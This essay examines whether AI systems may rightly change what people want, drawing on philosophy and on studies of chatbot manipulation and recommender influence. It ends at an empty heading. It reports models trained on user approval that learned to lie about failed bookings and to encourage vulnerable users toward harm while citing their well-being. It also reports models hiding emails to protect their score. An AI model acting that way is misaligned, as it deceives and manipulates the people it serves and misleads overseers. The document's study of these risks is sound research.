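Suppose the man in the city who knows the risks of whisky and loves it anyway rates a year of drinking at +5 and a year without the desire at −10, because he thinks life would be dull. An AI then removes the desire against his wishes. He now rates a sober year at +8 and a year of drinking at −5, and he is glad the AI did it.

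The council can't use his gratitude to decide which change the AI should make, because he would approve of either one afterwards. If the AI put the desire back, he would again rate drinking at +5 and sobriety at −10, and he would be glad of that too.

### Approval that the change produced

Thaler and Sunstein proposed judging nudges by whether they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) admitted some ambiguity in this test and distinguished several kinds of case. Sometimes people already know what they want, and a nudge helps them get it. Sometimes it helps them overcome a self-control problem. But sometimes the nudge itself creates the later preference, or people would have been content with either result. The later approval of the woman who has tried to quit drinking six times counts for something because she had a self-control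 problem, whereas the man who loves whisky had no such problem until the AI changed what he wanted.

A person's approval after a change can be a poor test of whether the change was acceptable. In *Nudging for changing selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) imagines that he prefers to remain childless but expects that, if he adopted a child, he would love the child and then prefer being a parent. If the government nudged him into adopting, he would be glad afterwards. But the government would have pushed him towards something he did not want, knowing that he would come to want it.

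People reason the same way about their own choices. Someone on a sofa on a winter's night may go for a run because she knows she will be glad she did, which seems sensible. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which the same reasoning is terrible. Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at about forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. She should wait, even though if she doesn't, she will love the child she has, will not wish for a different one, and will be glad she didn't wait.

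Requiring people's approval both before and after the change would protect the man who loves whisky, since he objects beforehand. Pettigrew thinks even this is not enough. He imagines someone who values life as a parent at 128 and a childless life at 120, but who would value them at 12 and 8 after becoming a parent. This person prefers parenthood at both times, so he would approve of a nudge towards it both before and after. Yet the nudge would take him from a life he would value at 120 to one he would value at 12.

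### Weighing one self against another

In his book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which he summarises in a blog post, Pettigrew treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, each with its own values. His solution is for the present self to choose on behalf of them all, using a weighted average of their values. It may give itself extra weight, but it must give the others some, unless it finds their values morally abhorrent.

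If the present self gets a weight of three-quarters and the future self a quarter, parenthood in the unhappy case is worth (¾ × 128) + (¼ × 12) = 99. That is less than the 120 for a childless life, so the government should not nudge Pettigrew toward parenthood, which seems right. In the happy case, he values parenthood at 8 now and would value it at 128 later, against a steady 12 for a childless life. Parenthood then averages (¾ × 8) + (¼ × 128) = 38, so his revised test allows the nudge he used as an objection to the original test. Any weight above one-thirtieth on the future self would give the same result.

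This is a serious weakness if an AI can affect how satisfied the future self will be. For the man who loves whisky, removing the desire scores (¾ × −10) + (¼ × 8) = −5.5 and leaving him alone scores 5, so the AI should leave him alone. But if it could make him so delighted with sobriety that he rated it above 50, removing the desire would score higher. Pettigrew wrote about governments that nudge people, which usually can't choose how happy their citizens will be with the result.

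Averaging also requires putting both selves' ratings on one scale. L. A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, doubts this is always possible. She studies transformative experiences, such as having a first child or fighting in a war, which people can't properly imagine beforehand and which change what they care about. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) conclude that asking people to judge for themselves gives no unique answer in such cases, because people might be happy with either choice. Paul and Sunstein think measures of welfare might settle the matter, despite serious questions about whether the two lives can be compared.

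### Wanting only what is available

A policy can also win people's approval without anyone trying to change what they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called this an adaptive preference, one that unintentionally adjusts to what a person can get. Elster used the idea to argue against judging social arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants, since an arrangement may have shrunk those wants. He did not object in the same way to people deliberately training themselves to want something else.

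A few years after a city closed its bars, a man might say that he never much liked whisky. His contentment would be weak evidence that the ban was harmless. Elster suggested a partial check: if someone is free to do something or not, a lack of alternatives can't explain what he wants. The city could reopen the bars for a few months and see whether the man went back.

Elster's check is less useful against an AI that removes desires directly. Whisky has been on sale throughout, and the man is free to buy it, but he no longer wants to. He would pass the check even though he had no say in the change. To find the problem, the council would have to look at how he lost the desire, as Ammann's criterion requires.

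### Asking in advance to be refused

A drinker might try to settle the question herself by deciding beforehand which of her later wishes should count. While sober on Sunday, she could tell her AI assistant to refuse to order wine for her, whatever she says on Friday night. Similarly, Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged to be untied.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote, Siththaranjan, Russell and Dragan, begins with a similar case. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot respect both her original wish and her present one.

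A passing craving and a real change of mind can lead to the same request, and waiting is one way to tell them apart. If the woman orders wine at eleven at night and is relieved the next day that the assistant refused, she still wants what she wanted on Sunday. If she has been sober for three months and calmly decides she would like a glass with dinner, an assistant that keeps refusing is holding her to a view she has given up. A sensible assistant might delay her order by a day and let her cancel the instruction with a week's notice.

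Some changes of mind last longer than a passing craving. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to, because he regards his ideals as essential to who he is. In middle age, he asks her to consent. Parfit thought that the wife might see her promise as made to the young man, so the older man can't release her from it.

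If the two men are that separate, the younger man has a claim to his wife's loyalty. But the older man then starts to look like a different person, and it is unclear why the younger man should decide what happens to the older man's property.

Doctors face this problem with advance directives, in which people say how they want to be treated if they become too ill to decide. In *Whose Preferences?*, Paul describes Mrs Black, who says in her directive that she does not want life-prolonging treatment if she can no longer recognise her friends and family. She develops dementia and no longer recognises them, but she is content and now wants the treatment. Paul argues that no higher-order preference resolves the conflict, and that her family should not treat the directive as a guide to what she now prefers. The woman who is relieved on Saturday differs from Mrs Black because she keeps returning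 to the same view.

Agreeing in advance to be refused wine is also safer than agreeing to stop wanting it. The woman would still want wine, as she would under a ban, and could object if her request was a mistake. An AI with the alcohol formula would gain from either request, and might learn to suggest them on Sunday mornings, when hangovers are worst.

### When the AI can change its own scorecard

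An AI usually learns from a reward function, a rule that gives each action a score. Designers typically assume that one fixed reward function represents what the person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues drop this assumption in what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. It has five parts:

- the situations that can arise
- the mental states the person can be in
- the actions the AI can take
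- a rule for how each action changes the situation and the person's mental state
- a separate reward function for each mental state

A person can score the same action differently in different mental states. Mental states here include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from human feedback don't separate them well.

A case is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to all the reward functions the person could come to have. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it then does nothing, he goes back to normal. He scores each action as follows:

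| Bob's state | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

The normal Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he wants the AI always to show it to him, even if he later stops being one. No policy is best for both, so the designers have to choose which Bob's scores count.

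### Why influence pays over longer periods

Suppose Bob scores each action as it happens and the scores are added up, much as a recommender counts clicks. When he is shown his first conspiracy theory, he gives that action −100 points. After that he is a conspiracy theorist, and he gives +100 for each later one.

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
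| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An AI leaves Bob alone unless it plans three or more steps ahead, in which case it turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

Changing the numbers doesn't settle whether the earlier or later Bob should decide. If the earlier Bob really hated the idea, he might say that −100 is too small and give it −1,000. The later Bob could then raise his own score to make sure that the AI kept the theories coming, and each could keep responding to the other with a more extreme score.

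Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions, where every action has certain effects and the change is permanent. If the person's long-run average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that adds up scores as they happen will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The result doesn't strictly cover Bob, because he can change back.

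Permanently removing the desire of the man who loves whisky can score higher than leaving him alone, because his objection counts only in the first year and his approval counts in every year after that. Leaving him alone scores 5 points a year. Removing the desire scores −10 in the first year, while he still judges it by his old preferences, and 8 in every later year. The totals are equal at 30 after six years, and removal leads by 38 to 35 after seven. Even if the first year scored −100, removal would lead after 37 years.

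Planning only one step ahead doesn't prevent influence either. Suppose a user gives ordinary news 5 points a day and clickbait 8, but feels cheated after seeing clickbait and gives everything 1 point from then on. An AI that plans for one day picks the clickbait. If it plans for three days, showing only news scores higher than starting with clickbait, but the best plan is to show news for two days and clickbait on the last, when there are no later scores to lower. These scores are invented, but the paper's example has the same pattern. YouTube looked into longer planning partly to avoid clickbait, but Carroll, Foote and colleagues warn that it could also let a recommender discover how to get its users addicted.

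It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by how long it expected the user to keep watching during that session. This predicted viewing time depends on what the system will recommend next, even though each choice looks like a one-step decision. Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that if engineers keep retraining such a system on its own results, it can come to behave as if it had planned the whole session. This requires accurate predictions, which real systems may not have.

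### Eight choices of whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might use when preferences can change.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The AI moves people into states in which they give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The AI can do anything that people will approve of once it has finished |
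| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The AI holds people to old preferences, or satisfies these at their later selves' expense |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on these, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the AI must leave preferences to develop as they would have without it | The AI may be able to do little or nothing |
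| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the AI can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Often only doing nothing is allowed |

Some of these objectives resemble those of existing systems. Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement come close to maximising real-time reward. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which is closer to final reward and may help explain why chatbots flatter their users. Final reward is the most permissive of the eight. A system maximising it would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist even over a single step, because Bob as he is at the end gives that step 100 points.

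Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it. In one example, a person gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences him. Once influenced, he gives 25 points when it does nothing and 20 when it influences him again. He prefers to be left alone in both states, but he scores both actions higher once influenced. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 15 points, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 45 (0 + 20 + 25).

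Counting only the person's initial preferences seems to remove the AI's incentive to change them, since later approval doesn't count. But it leads to preference lock-in, which Tomašev and colleagues found in their simulated assistants. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep him that way and pull him back if he starts to recover. Asking him again every year wouldn't necessarily help, because he would say he wanted to stay as he was.

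Lock-in can also affect harmless tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine a robot that plays a cooking game with a human partner who enjoys delivering finished dishes and has no interest in putting onions in pots. Doing a task makes the partner like it more. The robot's score depends on the partner's original tastes, so it has a reason to block the way to the onions, even when using them would help the team, and the partner never discovers that they would enjoy the task.

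An AI that counts only a person's initial preferences can also push him into a life he will hate. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI could motivate him to become one, but he would be miserable as a poet. If the AI counts only his initial preferences, it will make him a poet and keep him one. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because without the AI he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. Path-specific objectives with a natural baseline are a form of this approach, so they have the same weakness.

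Privileged reward lets designers avoid these results by choosing the right self to judge each case. The version from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would rely on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Nobody can ask this hypothetical person whether he would drink whisky, so in practice somebody else has to answer for him.

### Giving every self a veto

Unambiguous desirability is the strictest way of respecting everyone a person might become. A policy meets this condition only if, for every reward function the person could come to have:

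Expected score of the policy ≥ expected score of doing nothing

In Bob's case, showing him even one conspiracy theory would leave his normal self 110 points worse off than doing nothing, so the AI isn't allowed to show him any. Doing nothing always meets the condition, because it can't be worse than itself.

ParetoUD adds a second requirement, that no other acceptable policy would be better for one of the person's selves and at least as good for all the rest. This stops the AI from doing nothing when all of the person's selves would welcome help. Taylor, for example, can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Each of Taylor's possible selves thinks staying undecided is the worst result, so the AI may encourage either career. Doing nothing always satisfies the first requirement, but Taylor's case shows that it can fail the second. Kanwal and Tran are therefore wrong when they say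 in *Constructive Alignment* that doing nothing always satisfies ParetoUD.

In the alcohol city, the condition could allow treatment for the woman who has tried to quit six times, because she now wants to lose the craving and would be glad afterwards to have lost it. The AI could not treat the man who loves whisky, because his present self objects.

But the condition gives a veto to every self the AI could bring about, including those it has no intention of creating. Suppose the AI could also persuade the woman to be proud of her drinking. She would then object to the treatment, so the AI could not offer it even if it never meant to persuade her, and even though she has no objection now and would have none as the person she hopes to become. A more persuasive AI might therefore be allowed to do less for her. The city could ignore selves that only manipulation would produce, but it would then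 need to decide what counts as manipulation.

### Three verdicts on the man who loves whisky

The man's ratings give different answers over ten years, depending on which objective the AI follows.

| Objective | Leave him alone | Remove the desire | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × −10 = −100 | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | 10 × 5 = 50 | 10 × 8 = 80 | Removes the desire |
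| ParetoUD | 50 by his present self, −50 by his changed self | −100 by his present self, 80 by his changed self | Leaves him alone |

Under final reward, the man who still loves whisky at the end judges the first policy, and the man who has lost the desire judges the second. The AI removes the desire because the second man is more satisfied with his life. It would do so however strongly the man objects now, and whether the period is one year or ten.

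An AI that maximized initial reward would respect his objection, but only because he happens to love whisky at the start. Suppose another man lost his taste for drink years ago and now feels it coming back as he spends more time with old friends. An AI that counted only his initial preferences would try to stop this, perhaps by keeping him away from those friends. ParetoUD would not require the AI to intervene, because his future self would object.

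Leaving the whisky drinker alone seems right to me only in the sense that most people would accept it. Nobody has shown that his present self has better judgement than his later self, who has lived both with the desire and without it, while his present self has only lived with it. The best reason for siding with his present self is that the AI can't create that self to win its approval.

### Later approval within limits

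Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing. Their own design combines the two points of view. It requires the later self's endorsement, as final reward does, but also limits how far the AI may shift the person's preferences.

For the man who loves whisky, the limits would provide nearly all the protection, since he would approve at the end either way. Later endorsement is more useful for catching changes that people come to hate, such as Derek's life as a poet.

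The date of the final judgement also matters. A heavy drinker might regret quitting after ten days of withdrawal, be delighted after a year, and miss her old friends after five years. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the result depends on the date, and suggest that designers could require approval over a longer period instead. That would make it harder for an AI to aim for approval on a single day.

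### What the failures prove

Carroll, Foote and colleagues show that each of the eight objectives goes wrong in at least one small, invented example. One example is enough to prove that an objective isn't safe in every case, but the researchers did not test real people, so they don't show how often the objectives would fail in practice. They also assumed that the AI knows exactly how people would score each action and how their preferences would change, which a real system would have to guess. Because the objectives fail even with this knowledge, knowing more about what people want would not remove the problem.

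Acceptable compromises may still be possible. A ninth objective might do better, or one of the eight might work well enough in a narrow setting, such as a clinic that treats only people who ask. Carroll, Foote and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count.

They do have a more general argument against relying on the scores alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but once she has energy she wants more nudges. Her scores are the same as Bob's: +10 and −100 before the change, −100 and +100 after it. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but not let the recommender convert Bob. If they are right, any rule based only on the scores gets one of the cases wrong, because it has to treat them alike.

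A rule could treat Diana and Bob differently if it considered how the change happens and what the person thinks of being changed that way. Diana might have hired the trainer because she knew she would be too tired to start on her own, whereas Bob never asked anyone to make him a conspiracy theorist. The reward functions in the model can't express this difference directly, because they score the AI's actions and not the move from one set of preferences to another.

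## Whether AI systems change what people value, and do so unprompted

Bob, Diana and the AI systems that changed them are fictional. To find out whether real systems change what people value, researchers have to establish whether an AI can do so when told to, and whether it does so when given only some other goal.

An AI that tries to influence people more often does not necessarily influence them more. Researchers call the rate at which a system uses manipulative tactics its propensity, and its success in changing beliefs or behaviour its efficacy. Suppose one chatbot uses such tactics in 1% of its conversations and changes the person's mind in a fifth of those. Another uses them in 10% of its conversations but succeeds in one out of a hundred of those. Over a million conversations, the first changes 2,000 minds and the second 1,000, although the second uses manipulative tactics ten times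 as often.

### Five-minute conversations about right and wrong

The most direct evidence on values comes from a small experiment. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and described eight wrongs to them, such as a manager promoting his relative despite her poor work. Participants rated how immoral each one was on a scale from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated it again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, it talked about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

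The chatbot was instructed to push against the person's first rating. If someone rated the manager above 5, it brought up mitigating factors, such as the pressure he was under. If the rating was below 5, it raised irreversible harm or the better options he had ignored. It mainly asked questions, and it was not allowed to reveal which way it was steering. The table shows the average ratings.

| Conversation | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
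|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot pushed, and the change was still visible two weeks later. But the chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and ratings tend to drift there anyway because people who give an extreme answer once often give a milder one the next time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the neutral conversations by first rating. Those ratings hardly moved during the session, so the moral conversations did have an effect. Over the next two weeks, however, ratings that had started above 5 in the neutral conversations fell, while ratings from the leniency conversations stayed about the same. The effect probably lasted, but this later fall makes it hard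 to accept the paper's suggestion that it grew stronger.

The neutral chats also don't show why the ratings moved. Someone who rates the manager at 8 and then spends five minutes thinking about him might judge him less harshly without any steering. A better control would have been a chatbot that discussed the same case even-handedly.

Teng and colleagues detected no awareness of the influence, but they didn't ask participants whether they had noticed any. They compared how likeable and convincing participants found the two chatbots, and the scores did not differ significantly. These scores can't establish that participants were unaware, because someone could notice the influence and still like the chatbot.

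The measure is also narrow. A woman who decides that the manager was under pressure may still care about fairness as much as before. If her values had changed, her view of how severely he deserved punishment should probably have changed too. Punishment ratings shifted modestly right after the conversations. Two weeks later, they did not differ overall from the ratings of people who had neutral conversations, though they had risen among people whose chatbot argued for strictness. The chatbot's instructions mentioned only the immorality ratings, which may explain the weaker result. The strictness group had only 26 people, so the details are weak evidence.

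### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Akbulut and colleagues ran a far larger test of efficacy, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The experiments covered public policy, investment and health supplements. About a third read static information cards that favoured one side. The rest discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it only the covert goal of winning the person over and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

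Among participants who were neutral or already leaned towards the side that the cards or the AI favoured, the researchers counted how many moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale. Among those who leaned the other way, they counted how many switched sides.

| Outcome | Information cards | AI with only a covert goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
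| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: view strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: view strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI clearly beat the cards on policy and investment. It also affected what some people did. About 40% of those who discussed a policy with the AI agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who read cards. The researchers also invited people to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group invented for the study. About 15% did so after talking to the AI and 12% after reading the cards, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

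For health, however, the AI with only a covert goal strengthened people's preferences less often than the cards did, by a statistically significant margin. This may be partly because the health cards, which looked like reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions. An AI that can change how people invest may therefore be no better than cards at changing which supplement they want, and neither result necessarily applies to alcohol.

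### More manipulation did not reliably mean more influence

To measure the model's propensity to manipulate, Akbulut and colleagues had another AI search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses when the model was told to use them, and in 8.8% when the model was given only a covert goal.

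Yet the two versions of the model changed people's views on policy about equally often, so the extra fear and guilt seem to have had very little effect. On health, the AI with instructions to manipulate did better than the AI with only a goal, but the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations, so it is unclear whether the cues caused the difference.

People changed their beliefs less often in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. The model may have turned to fear when someone was already resisting, so this doesn't prove that fear backfires. The AI that counted these cues was also unreliable on difficult examples, agreeing with human raters only 57% of the time, though it matched the experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear ones.

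The 8.8% figure comes from a test in which the researchers told the model to persuade people but gave it no instruction to manipulate them, so it isn't the rate of unprompted manipulation. They came closer to testing unprompted behaviour in conversations with simulated people, where they asked one version of the model only to help the person reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its responses, compared with 22.3% when it had a covert goal and 64.5% when it had instructions to manipulate. Gemini therefore seems to manipulate rarely when its only task is to help.

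The AI in the alcohol city would fall between these versions, because it has a goal that persuasion would serve but nobody has told it to persuade anyone.

Indian participants were also more likely than British or American ones to commit to some action on health and policy, even though their views strengthened less often. A study that measured only beliefs would have missed this difference. In Google DeepMind's summary of the work, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) adds that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

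### What models learn from users' approval

A system may also learn to manipulate people during training, without any instruction to persuade. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest early demonstration. The researchers repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

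In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot therapist, and some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage these users even when they made up only 2% of the total. It identified them from details of their character and history, and kept giving everyone else sensible advice.

This kind of targeting is hard to catch. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data.

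In a task closer to the worry about desires, Williams and colleagues gave a model a booking tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that it had booked their trips. The researchers then used a second AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings and instead began to talk users out of wanting to travel, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is a small version of Russell's fear, since the model could not satisfy the request and tried to change what the user wanted instead.

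When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning, it nearly always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. That justification was plainly false in this experiment, but it would often be true in the alcohol city, so an overseer would find it harder to reject there.

The simulated users were language models, and the researchers decided what they would reward. The experiment therefore shows what training can teach a model, but not how many real people would reward the same behaviour. Training over longer conversations in theory gives a model more incentive to change people, but it was too unstable to produce worse behaviour.

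### What later tests of models have found

Later simulations suggest the same. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes models that learned to compete for sales, votes or attention. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing in a bidding game drifted towards deception without being instructed to deceive.

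Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found no consistent pattern of some models being more manipulative than others across tasks. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios and ranked them by how much they manipulated in each of five tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order and 0 that the orders were unrelated. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. With only six models, each correlation is rough, but good behaviour in one task seems to be weak evidence of good behaviour in another, so a city could not rely on a single test to choose the best model.

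The incentive to manipulate also depended on the task. When models had to describe products to a buyer, product quality mattered most, because an honest answer about a defective product would lose the sale. The alcohol city has a similar problem. Honest facts won't persuade the man who loves whisky, so an AI has more to gain from manipulating him.

One of Zaman and colleagues' tests gave the model a score that conflicted with its user's interests. The model sorted a manager's email, and under its instructions, messages on a certain topic, such as billing complaints, would count against its performance. In the version that permitted manipulation, four of the six models hid important messages on that topic far more often than they mishandled other messages. Claude almost never hid them. A metric can therefore lead some current models to act against the person they work for, though here they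 also had permission.

Models also use persuasive techniques in ordinary conversation. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) tested five models, without instructing them to persuade, in conversations with simulated users who wanted information or advice. All but three of the 7,657 responses contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to similar questions on Reddit.

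This is less alarming than it sounds, because the list of techniques included encouragement and logical argument, and logical argument alone appeared in 68.9% of the models' responses. A doctor who gave reasons for her advice would also count as persuading. Poungpeth and colleagues found persuasion nearly everywhere, while Akbulut and colleagues found manipulation in 1.9% of a helpful model's responses, largely because they counted different things. Neither figure measures whether anyone's mind changed.

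When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to be persuasive, the share of responses that invited people to reflect fell by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7%. An AI pursuing a goal may stop encouraging people to reflect well before it starts using fear.

### Real users who hand over their judgement

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to look for signs of changed values in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for value judgement distortion, in which a person comes to make moral judgements that don't fit their own values. They rated the potential for this as severe when someone systematically left moral judgements to the chatbot.

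That happened in one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 such conversations daily. The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted. They did find signs of other kinds of actual harm, including users who sent messages the chatbot had written and later regretted it because the words weren't really theirs.

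The failure to find a changed value proves little, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, because a transcript seldom shows what someone valued beforehand. People who regret sending a message may come back and say so, but people whose values have changed may see nothing to complain about because they don't miss what they used to value.

In many of these conversations, the user seems to have taken the lead by asking the chatbot who was right or what to do, and it told them. This is different from an AI that sets out to change someone, but training could still reward it. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Williams and colleagues had to invent users who rewarded bad behaviour, but these ratings suggest that some real users do so too. However, people who rate conversations may not be typical.

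### A field experiment on X

Recommender systems have had longer to affect people, and the evidence on them has improved. Earlier complaints about YouTube showed only what its algorithm recommended, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on users in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The sample was 4,965 users, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*.

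In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used X more, and their political opinions became more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. The researchers detected no change in which party people supported.

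Switching X's algorithm off had no comparable effect. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms also switched algorithms off and found no political effects. The X experiment suggests that this may be because the algorithms had already influenced users. Nature Asia reports that users on X's algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those accounts would still appear in a chronological feed, so removing the algorithm would not restore what people saw before it.

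This is the best field evidence that an AI system can shift what people care about without anyone asking it to persuade them, because political priorities are closer to values than factual beliefs are. It doesn't show that the shift served the algorithm's objective. Engagement and conservative opinions both rose, but the algorithm may have changed people's politics only as a side effect of picking posts they would react to. The lack of any reversal is more worrying for the alcohol city. If a reordered feed worked the same way there, switching it off after six months might not bring back anyone's interest in parties.

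### Influence that leaves people better informed

AI can also change minds for the better. In the best-known example, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, personalised conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, as Teng and colleagues recount. This can change desires too, since someone who stops believing that doctors are part of a plot may start to want treatment.

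Later work on political persuasion offers a likely reason for this success. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Lin and others in the US, Canada and Poland, in which AI won over voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence. This fits the earlier finding that AI persuades mainly by how much information it provides. But conspiracy beliefs may not respond exactly as political opinions do.

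The same ability can do harm. Poungpeth and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Costello and others reporting that language models can convince people to believe conspiracy theories. So the fact that an AI changed someone's mind is not evidence that its conclusion is true.

### Few studies measure lasting desires

The table compares what the main studies measured.

| Study | What the AI had to do | Whom it dealt with | What researchers measured | Last measurement |
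|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Shift a moral rating | Real people | Ratings of eight cases | Two weeks later |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Argue for one side | Real people | Beliefs, preferences and single choices | Same session |
| Williams and colleagues | Earn good ratings | Simulated people | The model's behaviour | No follow-up |
| Sharma and colleagues | Respond to users | Real people | Signs in conversations | Same conversation |
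| Gauthier and colleagues | Choose posts | Real people | Political attitudes and accounts followed | After seven weeks |

None of these studies tracked a desire over months to see whether an AI had changed it for good, as the Copenhagen semaglutide trial did with craving. The supplement experiment came closest, but it used fictitious supplements that participants had only just heard of. Such a new preference should be much easier to change than an established one, such as a love of whisky.

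Measuring how a model behaves also does not show how it affects people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studies chatbots with hidden incentives, argues that most tests of manipulation either overlook an important feature of real conversations or have no established link to changes in human belief. Zaman and colleagues can identify when a model misleads a simulated buyer, but not whether this would make a real buyer want the product.

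Part of the gap exists for ethical reasons. To test whether an AI can secretly remove a deep desire, researchers would have to let it try to remove one from someone who had not agreed to this. King says Google DeepMind is still working out how to study even deeply held beliefs ethically. Researchers could more easily run a trial with drinkers who want to cut down, telling an AI only to improve their health and then measuring their cravings for a year. This would show whether the AI tried to change their desires without being asked, but it would reveal little about people who want to keep a desire, like the man who wants to go on loving whisky.

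## Whether rules can limit preference-shaping by AI

Without waiting for such a trial, the European Union has banned some AI manipulation, effective February 2025, and leading AI companies have published their own rules on influencing users. The EU ban would probably not stop an AI that manipulates people out of a harmful desire, because the ban applies only when the manipulation is likely to cause significant harm. Some company rules have no such condition, but they work only if the model follows them.

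### What the EU bans

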